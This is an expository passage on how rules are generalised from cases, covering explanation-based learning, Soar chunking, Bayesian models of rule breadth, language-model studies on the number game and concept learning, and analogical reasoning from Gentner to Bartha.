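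The same leap occurs whenever a teacher means a narrower concept than the one the theory defines. To measure how often it fails, Flann and Dietterich used a theory that defined a broad chess concept, in which a king is in check and the opponent can win material after any legal reply. They tried to teach this concept and four special cases of it. In a general king fork, the piece that gives check also makes the capture. In a knight fork, that piece is a knight, and in a sliding fork, it is a piece that can move several squares along a line, such as a rook. In a skewer, the captured piece stands behind the king on the line of attack.

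They ran every method with two versions of the rules of chess, one written by Flann and the other written independently as a programming exercise. Explanation-based generalisation received one random example at a time, in 20 trials for each concept. A variant that keeps only the parts of the proof shared by several examples received 50 examples. A definition counted as correct only if it classified every unseen position as the teacher would.

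Both methods learned only the broadest concept correctly. For the special cases they mostly returned the broad concept again, sometimes with a restriction on the type of piece. The rules of chess don't require the piece that gives check to be the piece that captures, so the proof treats them as two pieces, and the generalised rule lets them differ even though a single piece did both in the example. More examples would not have helped, because neither method could express the missing condition with these theories. Someone could rewrite the theory to include the condition, but would first have to know which concept the program was supposed to learn.

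Flann and Dietterich's alternative, *induction over explanations*, starts from the shared parts of the proofs and then compares the details each example fills in. If a detail has the same value in every example, the method keeps that value as a condition. If two details always match, it requires them to match. For example, given a plastic cup and a china cup, each with sides and bottom of the same material, it learns the concept of a cup made of one material throughout. In their small cup theory, ordinary explanation-based generalisation can produce 2 definitions, the variant that uses several examples can produce 3, and induction over explanations can produce 58.

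Induction over explanations learned all five chess concepts with both versions of the rules. However, the test suited it well, since the special cases differ from the broad concept in just the kinds of condition that it looks for. It also needed more examples, because it has to distinguish real conditions from coincidences. In Flann and Dietterich's simplified model, k irrelevant features each take one of d equally likely values. The probability that m examples have exposed every coincidence is then

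(1 − (1/d)ᵐ⁻¹)ᵏ

With ten irrelevant features that can each take eight values, five examples are enough for a probability above 99%, and with a hundred such features six are enough. With one example the probability is zero because nothing has varied yet, so the method keeps every detail and the rule covers little beyond the original position.

It learns even more slowly when some kinds of example are rare. It needed 8 random examples to be 99% likely to have the right definition of a knight fork, but 35 for the general king fork. Only about one in ten king forks involves a knight, so the first few examples often all involve sliding pieces. ID3, a program that learns decision trees without a theory, needed 3,327 examples to classify knight forks with 90% accuracy. Flann and Dietterich admit that they described the positions to ID3 very poorly, so this gap exaggerates the value of the theory.

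### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a general framework for building programs that reason and learn, has a related mechanism called *chunking*. Its developers arrived at it independently, and Rosenbloom and Laird (1986), in *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, call it "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalisation. When a Soar program's rules do not settle what to do next, the program sets up a subgoal and works on the problem there. When this produces a result for the original problem, Soar traces back through the rules that contributed to it. It collects the facts about the original problem that those rules tested and makes them the conditions of a new rule, or chunk. In a similar situation later, the chunk gives the result in a single step.

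The record of which rules fired serves as the proof, and its level of detail affects how general the chunk is. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the current Soar manual, compares two versions of Soar on column subtraction. The older version recorded mainly the particular values that matched. One of its chunks applied only to a fixed set of values, including the digits 0 and 7, and gave the answer 3. The newer version also records why each value matched, so its chunk requires only that the upper digit be smaller than the lower one and that similar relations hold in the neighbouring columns. The same arithmetic program learned 1,263 rules under the older version and 8 under the newer one.

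A chunk is overgeneral if it can apply in situations where the original reasoning would never have occurred. This happens when the chunk's conditions omit something the reasoning depended on. Suppose a program approves a plan because its subgoal contains no objection to it. Soar has no clear way to work out what would have put an objection there, so it leaves that condition out, and the chunk may later approve plans for which the full reasoning would have produced an objection. Similarly, when a program takes a step only because it has ruled out all the others, the chunk by default omits the reasons for that choice. The conditions can also omit facts that the program recalled from long-term memory into the subgoal.

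Soar can reject chunks that depend on something being absent from the subgoal, but this filter is off by default because it would block all learning in some programs. The manual lists no filters for the other sources of error in the version of Soar it describes. The way a programmer encodes a problem also affects how general the chunks are. Flann and Dietterich cite a finding by John Laird, one of Soar's developers, that this effect was strong for a sliding-tile puzzle.

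In the manual, a chunk is correct if it gives exactly the result that the program's own reasoning would have given, whether or not that result is true. If that reasoning contains a mistake, a correct chunk repeats it but skips the steps where someone might have noticed it.

### Explanations without a proof

The cup example comes from an earlier program, ANALOGY, by Patrick Winston and colleagues. Instead of a general theory of cups, ANALOGY had a library of familiar objects with notes on what caused what. A brick's flat bottom made it stable, for example, and a suitcase's handle made it liftable. ANALOGY used these notes to explain why the cup was stable and liftable, and then generalised as if what was true of one object were true of all. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it had no valid basis for doing so. The pail-cup illustrates the problem, since the kind of handle that makes a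 suitcase liftable does not make a good cup.

A language model that explains a case in ordinary prose is in a similar position unless something checks its reasoning. The explanation may pick out the right features, as an incomplete economic theory can pick out cash reserves. But it can also leave out a necessary condition, which would make a proof fail, and still read just as well. There is also no stated theory whose reliability would carry over to the rule. The model may explain two cases using general assumptions that conflict, and nothing would reveal the conflict. An agent that misexplains its own failure will draw the wrong lesson from it. Long explanations are especially likely to contain an error. If each of five independent links has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%.

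Where a formal theory exists, as in circuit design, a program can check the model's explanation as a proof, and the rule can then be trusted as much as one from explanation-based generalisation. Elsewhere, someone can write out each link in the explanation as a general claim and test it on other cases. For example, a model's explanation might be that the private email went to the wrong Martin because the mail program suggests whichever contact the writer used most recently. The writer can easily test this by emailing one of two other people who share a first name, then typing the first three letters of that name to see which address the program suggests. If it suggests the other person, the explanation is wrong, and it no longer supports a lesson about taking extra care after writing to a business contact.

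## How broad the rule should be

A test with two other contacts could confirm that the mail program suggests whichever contact the writer used last, but it would not show how broad the rule should be. The same thing may happen in every mail program, or in any software that completes what people type. Knowing that a kind is homogeneous helps only once the writer has decided which kind the mishap belongs to. Bayesian models calculate breadth by giving each candidate rule a starting probability, adjusting it according to how well the rule accounts for the cases, and predicting by averaging over the rules that remain.

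### Averaging over rules

Suppose a doctor examines one healthy patient and measures a hormone level of 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. The doctor assumes that healthy levels form an unbroken range, but doesn't know where it starts or ends. If the range covered exactly five whole numbers, it could be 56–60, 57–61, 58–62, 59–63 or 60–64. Four of these ranges include 61, three include 62 and only one includes 64. If all five are equally likely, the probability that a level is healthy falls from 0.8 at 61 to 0.2 at 64. The decline is gradual because the probability is an average over all five ranges, even though each range has a sharp cutoff.

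The doctor doesn't know the width of the range either. Averaging over many widths turns the straight decline into a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard used this reasoning to explain a regularity in experiments on generalisation, and *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarises the work. A learner's tendency to respond to a new stimulus as it did to an old one falls almost exponentially with the distance between them, meaning how different they seem. Shepard derived the curve by assuming that the learner takes the old stimulus to lie somewhere in a region where the same consequence follows, and knows nothing else about the region's location, size or shape.

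### The size principle

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied the same approach to a game with the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A computer program accepts some of these numbers according to a hidden rule. The player sees one or more numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, and judges which others it would accept. By Bayes' rule,

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

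where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the likelihood, the probability of seeing these examples if the rule is true. If a rule covers |h| numbers and each is equally likely to be picked, the probability of any one of them is 1/|h|. For n independent picks, the likelihood is therefore 1/|h|ⁿ if the rule covers all the examples, and zero if it misses any.

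This gives the *size principle*: among rules that fit the examples, narrower ones have a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 64, and 50 even numbers from 2 to 100. After the single example 16, the likelihood favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. If the hidden rule were "even numbers", all four examples would be very unlikely to be powers of two.

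The table applies the principle to a player who considers only six rules and starts by thinking them equally likely.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Probability after 16 | Probability after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.9998 |
| Square numbers | 10 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Multiples of eight | 12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
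| All numbers up to 100 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00001 |

To predict whether the program accepts a new number, the player adds up the probabilities of the rules that cover it. After the single example 16, the sum is 0.76 for 32, 0.37 for 24 and 0.07 for 10. After all four examples, 32 is almost certain, and 24 and 10 are almost ruled out.

A single case can fit both broad and narrow rules, so the choice between them depends largely on the prior. If the player had started out thinking "even numbers" ten times as likely as "powers of two", "even numbers" would still be slightly more likely after the player saw the number 16. After four examples that fit both rules, "powers of two" would lead by about 480 to 1.

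The prior also has to stop the rule from becoming too narrow. The rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" covers only 2, 8, 16 and 64, so its likelihood after the four examples is about five times that of "powers of two". After one example, the rule with the highest likelihood is that the program accepts only 16. People reject such rules because they seem contrived, and the model can represent this only through the prior.

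More cases can therefore make a rule narrower, depending on how varied they are. After one healthy patient with a hormone level of 60, the narrowest range that fits contains one whole number, and the narrowest that also reaches 70 contains 11, so the likelihood ratio is 11 in favor of the narrower range. If two more healthy patients have levels of 61 and 62, the ranges contain 3 and 11 numbers, and the ratio rises to (11/3)³, or about 49. If their levels are 30 and 50 instead, the ranges contain 31 and 41 numbers, and the ratio is only about 2.3.

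### How the examples were chosen

The size principle depends on the examples being random draws from the numbers the rule covers. Suppose instead that the player picks 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the program answers "yes" each time. Both "powers of two" and "even numbers" predict four yeses with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answers favour neither rule. A player who applied the size principle anyway would favour the narrower rule by 4,800 to 1, only because of which numbers they chose to try. To learn which rule is right, the player should try a number that only one of the rules covers, such as 10.

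Experience often resembles this second version of the game. If someone misdirects four private emails in a month, concluding that only email needs checking would be reasonable if those mistakes were a random sample of all the situations in which checking matters. But someone who spends the whole day on email and rarely makes a payment would probably make four email mistakes and no payment mistakes even if payments were just as risky. How broad a rule the cases support therefore also depends on how the learner came across them.

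### The number game with people

Tenenbaum had eight people rate the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to a hidden concept. After one example, their ratings varied only a little from number to number. Given 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87, so both arithmetic and closeness to the example mattered. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every test number near 0 or 1 according to whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple arithmetic rule, ratings fell below 0.5 for numbers two or three above the highest example or below the lowest.

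The Bayesian model reproduces all three patterns by averaging over 5,083 rules, consisting of arithmetic properties and every interval of consecutive numbers. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in the ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%. It matched the ratings after one example, but its predictions stayed too broad after four. A version that chose the narrowest rule accounted for 47% and generalized too little after one example.

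Tenenbaum found the same shift in an experiment with photographs and invented words. People who saw one dalmatian called a "blicket" extended the word more readily to things that were more similar to it. After seeing three, they quickly limited the word to dalmatians. The model accounted for 98% of the variance, but Tenenbaum had built its candidate categories from the participants' similarity judgements. The fit therefore mainly supports the way the model weighs the candidates.

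### The number game with language models

Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi later collected yes/no answers from 606 people for 255 sets of one to four numbers. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the same 255 sets to o1-mini, an OpenAI model, and asked it about each number from 1 to 100 ten times. They compared the answers of people, o1-mini and several versions of the Bayesian model, using a divergence measure that runs from 0 (identical answers) to 1.

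| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, settings fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable rule only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Rule with the highest likelihood, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Given only 15, 10 or 43, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared an arithmetic property with the example, whereas o1-mini accepted little besides the example. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were. The version of the model that best matches o1-mini ignores the prior and picks the rule with the highest likelihood. After one example, that rule is an interval containing only the example, which is narrower than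 a prior would normally allow.

The comparison may exaggerate this difference. Each human figure averages the answers of at least nine people, so a number that three in ten accept scores 0.3. If a model answers "no" whenever the probability of "yes" is below 0.5, it will reject that number in all ten runs, and the number will score 0. After one example, the Bayesian model gives most numbers a probability below 0.5, so a sensible player could appear not to generalise.

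The table also casts some doubt on the size principle as an account of how people generalize, since dropping it from the standard model slightly improved the match with their answers. Tenenbaum's original result came from far fewer people and a few carefully chosen sets. People may apply the principle much more when a coincidence is as striking as four powers of two.

Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B, which generalised less systematically than o1-mini. All four models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Bazigaran and Sohn call for tests of newer models.

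*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and four other language models from the same period on the number game and on a version with cities. Austin, Dallas and Houston fit both "cities in Texas" and "cities in the United States", but suggest Texas. When asked directly, the models showed no strong preference for the narrowest rule as examples accumulated. Gaps in their knowledge of the numbers and cities did not explain this. When the prompt listed the properties of each example and of the number in question, the preference appeared, and on the number game GPT-4o came close to the human pattern.

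Perhaps the models could weigh candidate rules but did not generate them unprompted. However, listing the properties also made the task easier. A model could appear to prefer narrow rules, without reasoning about coincidence, by accepting only numbers that had every property the examples shared.

More recent work on the same human data shows that the transformer design is not the obstacle. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a transformer with 30 million parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 rounds of the game generated from Tenenbaum's model. On 51 held-out sets, its answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. They then trained it further on human answers to 178 other sets. Its correlation with people on the held-out sets rose from 0.65 to 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian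 model. A network trained only on the human answers reached 0.54, so training first on the Bayesian model's data helped.

The further training corrected some of the Bayesian model's predictions about which rules people would consider. Given 66 and 78, that model assigns a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a rule most people overlook or find unconvincing. Lake and colleagues also adjusted the Bayesian model itself. Refitting the prior of every rule raised its correlation with people only to 0.67, but letting some of a rule's numbers count as likelier examples than others raised it to 0.78. This suggests that, contrary to the size principle's assumption, people do not treat all the numbers a rule covers as equally likely examples.

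### Learning from many labelled objects

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) were more favourable, concluding in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* that language models fit human rule learning at least as well as the best Bayesian models do. In their task, the learner works out what an invented word such as "wudsy" means. It sees small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, labels each object as wudsy or not, and then receives the correct labels. The word's meaning is one of 112 rules, from "blue" to "the same colour as another object in the set".

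Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, correctly labelled 84% of the last quarter of objects without special training, the same share as people. After Loo and colleagues tuned it on human responses, it accounted for 84.8% of the variance in people's answers to new lists of objects, more than the Bayesian models. It did about equally well on 20 rules left out of the tuning.

This is compatible with o1-mini's poor results after one number, because the tasks differ. Each list in Loo and colleagues' task had about 75 objects, so the accuracy figures barely measure generalisation from the first. The learner also saw objects that the word did not apply to. A green circle that isn't wudsy rules out "circles", however many wudsy circles came before it. The objects were also chosen at random, regardless of whether the rule covered them, so the size principle doesn't apply. Finally, the closest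 match with people came after tuning on human answers, and o1-mini had no such tuning.

A learner can label the objects it meets well while using a rule with quite a different scope from the true one. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, the statements agreed with its own labels about 96% of the time. For rules built from "and", "or" and "not", its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in 44% of cases, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. For rules about relations between objects, its final statement was never equivalent to the true rule. When the true rule was "larger than a blue object", GPT-4 gave "large and (blue or yellow)", which fitted 78% of the labels it had seen.

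### Simple rules and narrow rules

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models find simple rules. They generated small fictional worlds in which invented kinds form a tree, much as tigers are cats and cats are mammals. They then hid some of the facts and asked a model to propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations. An answer was weakly correct if it explained all the observations, and strongly correct if it also matched the hidden facts, which were the simplest explanation. If the hidden fact is "all rodents are mammals", the pair "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" might explain every observation, but it uses two hypotheses when one is enough.

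With one hidden fact and the shallowest tree, all the models in the basic test were right more than 80% of the time. With several hidden facts, adding one level to the tree lowered most models' accuracy from above 80% to below 50%. GPT-5.4, the newest of the seven models tested, and OpenAI's o3 did better. In the shallower worlds, their answers often explained nearly everything but were less often the simplest explanation, and they missed the simplest explanation more often as the trees grew deeper. Some models repeated an observation as a hypothesis, which is the narrowest possible rule.

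A low score on this test does not always mean poor judgement, because the simplest answer tends to be the broadest. "All rodents are mammals" implies that beavers are mammals, which the two narrower hypotheses leave open. It earns full marks because Sun and Saparov put that fact into the world before hiding it. Outside such a world, the broad rule may have exceptions. If the observed animals were a random sample of those with the property, the size principle would also favour the narrower rules. A Bayesian model treats simplicity and narrowness separately, with simplicity in the prior and narrowness in the likelihood.

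### Categories learned in pretraining

Language models also have something like a prior on how far a property extends. People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone are more likely to expect it in sparrows than in whales. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied whether and how models acquire this habit in pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a large body of text. They invented eight things with made-up names and arranged them in a tree, so that those on the same branch shared properties. They mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of two families of open models, without describing the tree. They also gave one thing an extra property and measured how likely the models were to assign it to the others.

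The models extended a thing's extra property to its closest relative more readily than they extended the properties of more distant things to that relative. This difference disappeared when the team removed the shared properties from the text, so it came from how properties clustered in the training data. The result is more encouraging than Cacioli's test of overhypotheses, perhaps because these models had already learned something about every name. Although the extra property belonged to a single thing, the models read about it throughout 5,000 training steps, so they did not learn it from one exposure.

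Models with more pretraining showed a stronger preference for close relatives, but larger models showed a weaker one when the amount of data stayed the same. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that large models memorise separate facts so quickly that they gain less from representing the categories. In support of this, larger models in one of the families did learn the individual facts faster. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and a richer set of facts might change the pattern.

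The learned categories were also easy to displace. The preference faded once training no longer included the sentences about the invented things, and a prompt with enough examples of a different grouping could override it. How far a language model extends a fact can therefore depend on the surrounding text as well as the model's training.

### Bears, all bears and some bears

Often a learner hears a general statement instead of seeing a case, and the wording indicates how broad the rule is. "All bears have the T9 hormone" covers every bear, while "some bears have the T9 hormone" leaves open whether the next bear has it. "Bears have the T9 hormone" is a *generic*, a statement about a kind that can be true despite exceptions, just as "dogs are friendly" can be true even if one dog is unfriendly. Susan Gelman and colleagues found in 2002 that adults and children from the age of four were most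 willing to extend a new property to a particular animal after hearing "all", less willing after a generic and least willing after "some".

In *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026) repeated the experiment with models that process both images and text. Only two of the ten models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, reliably passed preliminary tests of recognising objects and understanding "all" and "some". Both then showed the same order as people across 100 categories and 40 phrasings, whether the question came with a picture of the animal or referred to "my bear". Generics had less effect for inanimate things than for animals.

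The wording of a lesson can make it broader than the evidence supports. One misdirected email supports the lesson "some filled-in addresses are wrong". If the writer drops "some" and records "filled-in addresses are wrong", a model that reads this as a general rule will be more likely to expect a mistake in the next address, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

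## Carrying a rule from one domain to another by analogy

To apply the lesson from the misdirected email to an online pharmacy order, a person has to work out what in the order corresponds to the address, however broadly the writer words the lesson. This matching is the core of *analogy*, a comparison between situations whose parts are related in the same way, even if the parts look nothing alike. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed rules for how people do this matching.

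### From the solar system to the atom

An analogy depends on shared relations, not on the number of shared features. "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200, because only the relation "half of" matters. Gentner therefore separates *attributes*, which describe one object ("the sun is yellow"), from *relations*, which link two or more ("the planet revolves around the sun"). A *higher-order relation* links whole statements, as when one fact causes another.

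To interpret an analogy, a person pairs the objects in the source with objects in the target, drops their attributes and tries to carry over the relations. People prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system rather than isolated ones, which Gentner calls the *systematicity principle*.

In the analogy "the atom is like the solar system", the first step pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. The second step takes what the person knows about the solar system and substitutes the new names wherever the rules allow.

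| Solar system | Rule applied | Inference about the atom |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | Drop attributes | None |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | Drop isolated relations | None |
| The sun attracts the planet | Keep connected relations | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | Keep connected relations | The nucleus is more massive than the electron |
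| The attraction makes the planet revolve around the sun | Keep higher-order relations | The attraction makes the electron revolve around the nucleus |

The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet. These two relations have the same form, but only "more massive than" carries over to the new domain, because it is tied to the other relations in the system. If the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it, but swapping their temperatures would not change the orbits.

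The statements from the mapping in the right-hand column are only candidates, and someone still has to check them. Physicists checked and gave up the idea that electrons travel in orbits like planets. Planets also attract one another, and this relation belongs to the same system of forces, so we might infer from the mapping that the electrons in a larger atom attract one another too, when in fact they repel one another.

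Gentner places analogies and general laws on a continuum. "The atom is a central force system" carries over the same relations as "the atom is like the solar system", but its source contains only a central object and a peripheral one, so there are no details such as the sun's color to discard. Stating a general rule thus amounts to dropping the details before anyone knows what the target will be.

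In the email example, the address corresponds to the dose and sending corresponds to placing the order. The part worth carrying over is that software filled in a value, nobody looked at it, and this caused a mistake that could not be undone. This suggests checking the dose. If the writer also believes that the mail program went wrong by suggesting the most recent contact, that belief carries over as a guess that the pharmacy's website suggests the most recent dose, though the website may work quite differently.

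### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker to test whether people solve problems this way. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that their effects add up only where they meet.

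Before seeing the puzzle, some students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all have mines that a large force would set off. The general divides the army into small groups, which converge on the fortress along different roads. The fortress corresponds to the tumour and the army to the rays. The match is imperfect because the mines threaten the army, while the danger from the rays is to the surrounding tissue.

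The table shows how many students found the solution with converging rays, including those who gave only part of it.

| What students received | Found the solution |
|---|---|
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story to reread, with instructions to try using it | 76% of 47 |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, with a hint to use them | 92% of 12 |
| The same three stories, no hint | 20% of 15 |
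| Only the relevant story, memorised, no hint | 41% of 17 |

The hint said only that one of the stories might help, without saying which one or how. Students with and without it recalled the fortress story equally well, averaging about 33 of its 43 statements. All of them recalled that the roads ran outward like the spokes of a wheel, the detail that makes the solution possible. Those without the hint could probably have applied the story, but most never thought of it. The 20% may be too high, because two of the three successful students said they had not considered using the stories.

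The groups were small, but *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) gives similar figures for the whole series of experiments: about 10% of students find the solution without a story, 30% with a story, and 75% with a story and a hint.

A story can also steer people away from other ideas. In the 1980 experiments, 28% of students without a story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with only 2% of those who had read about the general. When Gick and Holyoak kept the general's situation the same but changed the ending so that he used a single open supply route, seven students out of ten suggested sending the rays down an open passage such as the oesophagus.

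### What brings a case to mind

Holyoak and Koh suggest that a problem reminds people of an earlier case through the features the two share, and the features people notice first are often superficial. They call a feature *structural* if it affects whether the solution works and *surface* if it doesn't. For example, the fortress's stone construction is a surface feature, whereas the several roads leading to it are a structural one.

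They tested students whose psychology textbook covered the tumour puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass. Without any hint, 81% of these 21 students suggested aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10% of the 10 students whose textbooks did not cover the puzzle. A laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is, which probably explains most of the improvement over the results with the fortress story. But these students had also seen an illustrated explanation of the tumour puzzle and discussed it in class, so they may have learned it better.

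Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is a poor model of how people use their own experience. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment that met this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. They had to persuade someone with an analogy. When the situation resembled a film in both surface and structure, 70% used the film, and when it shared only the structure, 30% did. Experts are better at recalling cases by structure alone, perhaps because they have learned technical terms for the relations that matter in their field.

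Someone who has learned from one email to distrust filled-in fields may therefore order the wrong dose without thinking of the email. The rule could be right and broad enough to cover the pharmacy, but still not come to mind there.

### Comparing two stories

In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried to help people transfer a lesson by making it more abstract when they first learned it. With a single story, asking people to summarise it, stating the underlying principle or showing the principle in a diagram didn't help much. People who read two stories and described how they were alike often worked out a *schema*, a general description of the problem and its solution. The better the schema, the more likely they were to solve the tumour puzzle. The same principles and diagrams were very helpful when people read two stories.

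In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) tested 77 students to separate the benefit of reading a second relevant story from the benefit of comparing the two stories. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw buckets of water at it all at once.

| Stories and task | Solved before the hint | Solved in total |
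|---|---|---|
| One relevant, one unrelated; no comparison | 25% | 30% |
| One relevant, one unrelated; compared | 16% | 53% |
| Two relevant; no comparison | 16% | 74% |
| Two relevant; compared | 47% | 68% |

Reading two relevant stories without comparing them did not make students better at noticing the connection on their own. But once they had the hint, they did as well as students who had compared the stories. In this experiment, comparison mainly helped students notice that the stories applied.

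The second story probably helps because it varies the surface details. Soldiers, mines and a fortress appear in only one story, while the converging forces appear in both. A reader with a single story has to guess which details matter. Flann and Dietterich's induction over explanations needs a second example for the same reason. However, students who compare stories also spend more effort on them, and Catrambone and Holyoak could not rule out that the effort alone caused the improvement.

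The benefit also did not last. In a second experiment, students filled in an unrelated questionnaire for half an hour between the stories and the puzzle. Only 11% of those who had compared the stories then solved it without a hint, against 10% of those who had not. After a week the figures were 7% and 6%. None of these is better than the roughly 10% the researchers expected from students who had read no story. In later experiments students did notice the connection after a week and in a new setting, but they needed three stories, detailed questions about the relevant parts, and a puzzle reworded to stress what it shared with the stories.

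### When an analogy is a good argument

People can apply a case fluently and still be wrong. In another of the 1980 experiments, students first solved the general's problem for themselves. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment over time. This would not work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. Soldiers who arrive separately can regroup near the fortress, but weak rays can't wait for one another near the tumour. (The students had instructions to write down every idea, so some may not have believed in this one.)

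Nobody has found a general formula that separates good analogies from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

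A preference for connected systems of relations does not solve the problem either. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, which made it less like Antarctica, yet the case for life is stronger for that period. The microbes survive despite the cold, so removing that similarity strengthens the argument. To judge the analogy, a person has to know how cold affects the microbes, which can't be learned from the form of the comparison.

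The philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements in 1966 for analogies in science:

- The source and target share observable properties.
- In the source, the shared properties are causally related to the property that the reasoner wants to carry over.
- The target is not known to lack any property or causal relation that is essential to the source.

Hesse's second requirement explains what is wrong with the swan example, but all three of her requirements are too strict. Mathematicians use analogies even though mathematics involves no observation or causation. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Since metal points attract the fluid, he predicted in 1749 that they would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties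 and attraction to metal points, but the prediction was still reasonable. Whether a difference is essential, which matters for the third requirement, depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

In 2010, Paul Bartha published two conditions for a plausible argument by analogy. The first, *prior association*, requires a clear connection in the source between the features it shares with the target and the feature to be carried over. This connection may be a cause, a correlation or a proof. The second, *potential for generalisation*, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it.

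Suppose a mathematician knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and conjectures that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. On Bartha's account, the mathematician should list the concepts and assumptions used in the proof for rectangles and check whether any of them lacks a counterpart in three dimensions. As in explanation-based generalisation, the proof shows which features matter, but here it covers only rectangles, so the claim about boxes remains a conjecture.

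The fortress story passes the same test. Dividing the army works because each group is too small to set off the mines, but the groups' strength adds up at the fortress. Weak rays from several directions likewise spare the tissue and add up at the tumour. The mines threaten the army while the rays threaten the tissue, but this difference doesn't matter because in both cases the full force can't travel along one path. Having only one source of rays, as in an example from Holyoak and Koh, would be a critical difference because the solution needs forces from several directions.

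An analogy that meets these conditions often shows only that an idea is worth testing. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds chemically similar to morphine as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed the guess, and those tests, not the analogy, are the reason to rely on the drug.

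### Whether an analogy needs a general rule

Aristotle described an argument that goes from one case to another through a rule. In his example, the Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil, so war against neighbours is an evil, and therefore it would be an evil for the Athenians to fight their neighbours the Thebans. Davies wrote out the same two-step inference.

The philosopher Trudy Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, objects to reading a general rule into every analogy. Someone who compares two cases usually hasn't stated a rule. A critic who supplies one, and assumes it rests on the single source case, turns the argument into a weaker one, a hasty generalisation. Govier cites the logician Stephen Barker, who pointed out that the conclusion about one new case is more probable than the rule about all such cases.

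Under the flat prior Beta(1, 1), after one success, a second is much more likely than ten more in a row. Drawing a conclusion about one new case is therefore safer than adopting a rule that covers ten, although, as Davies argued, it needs the same kind of justification as the rule.

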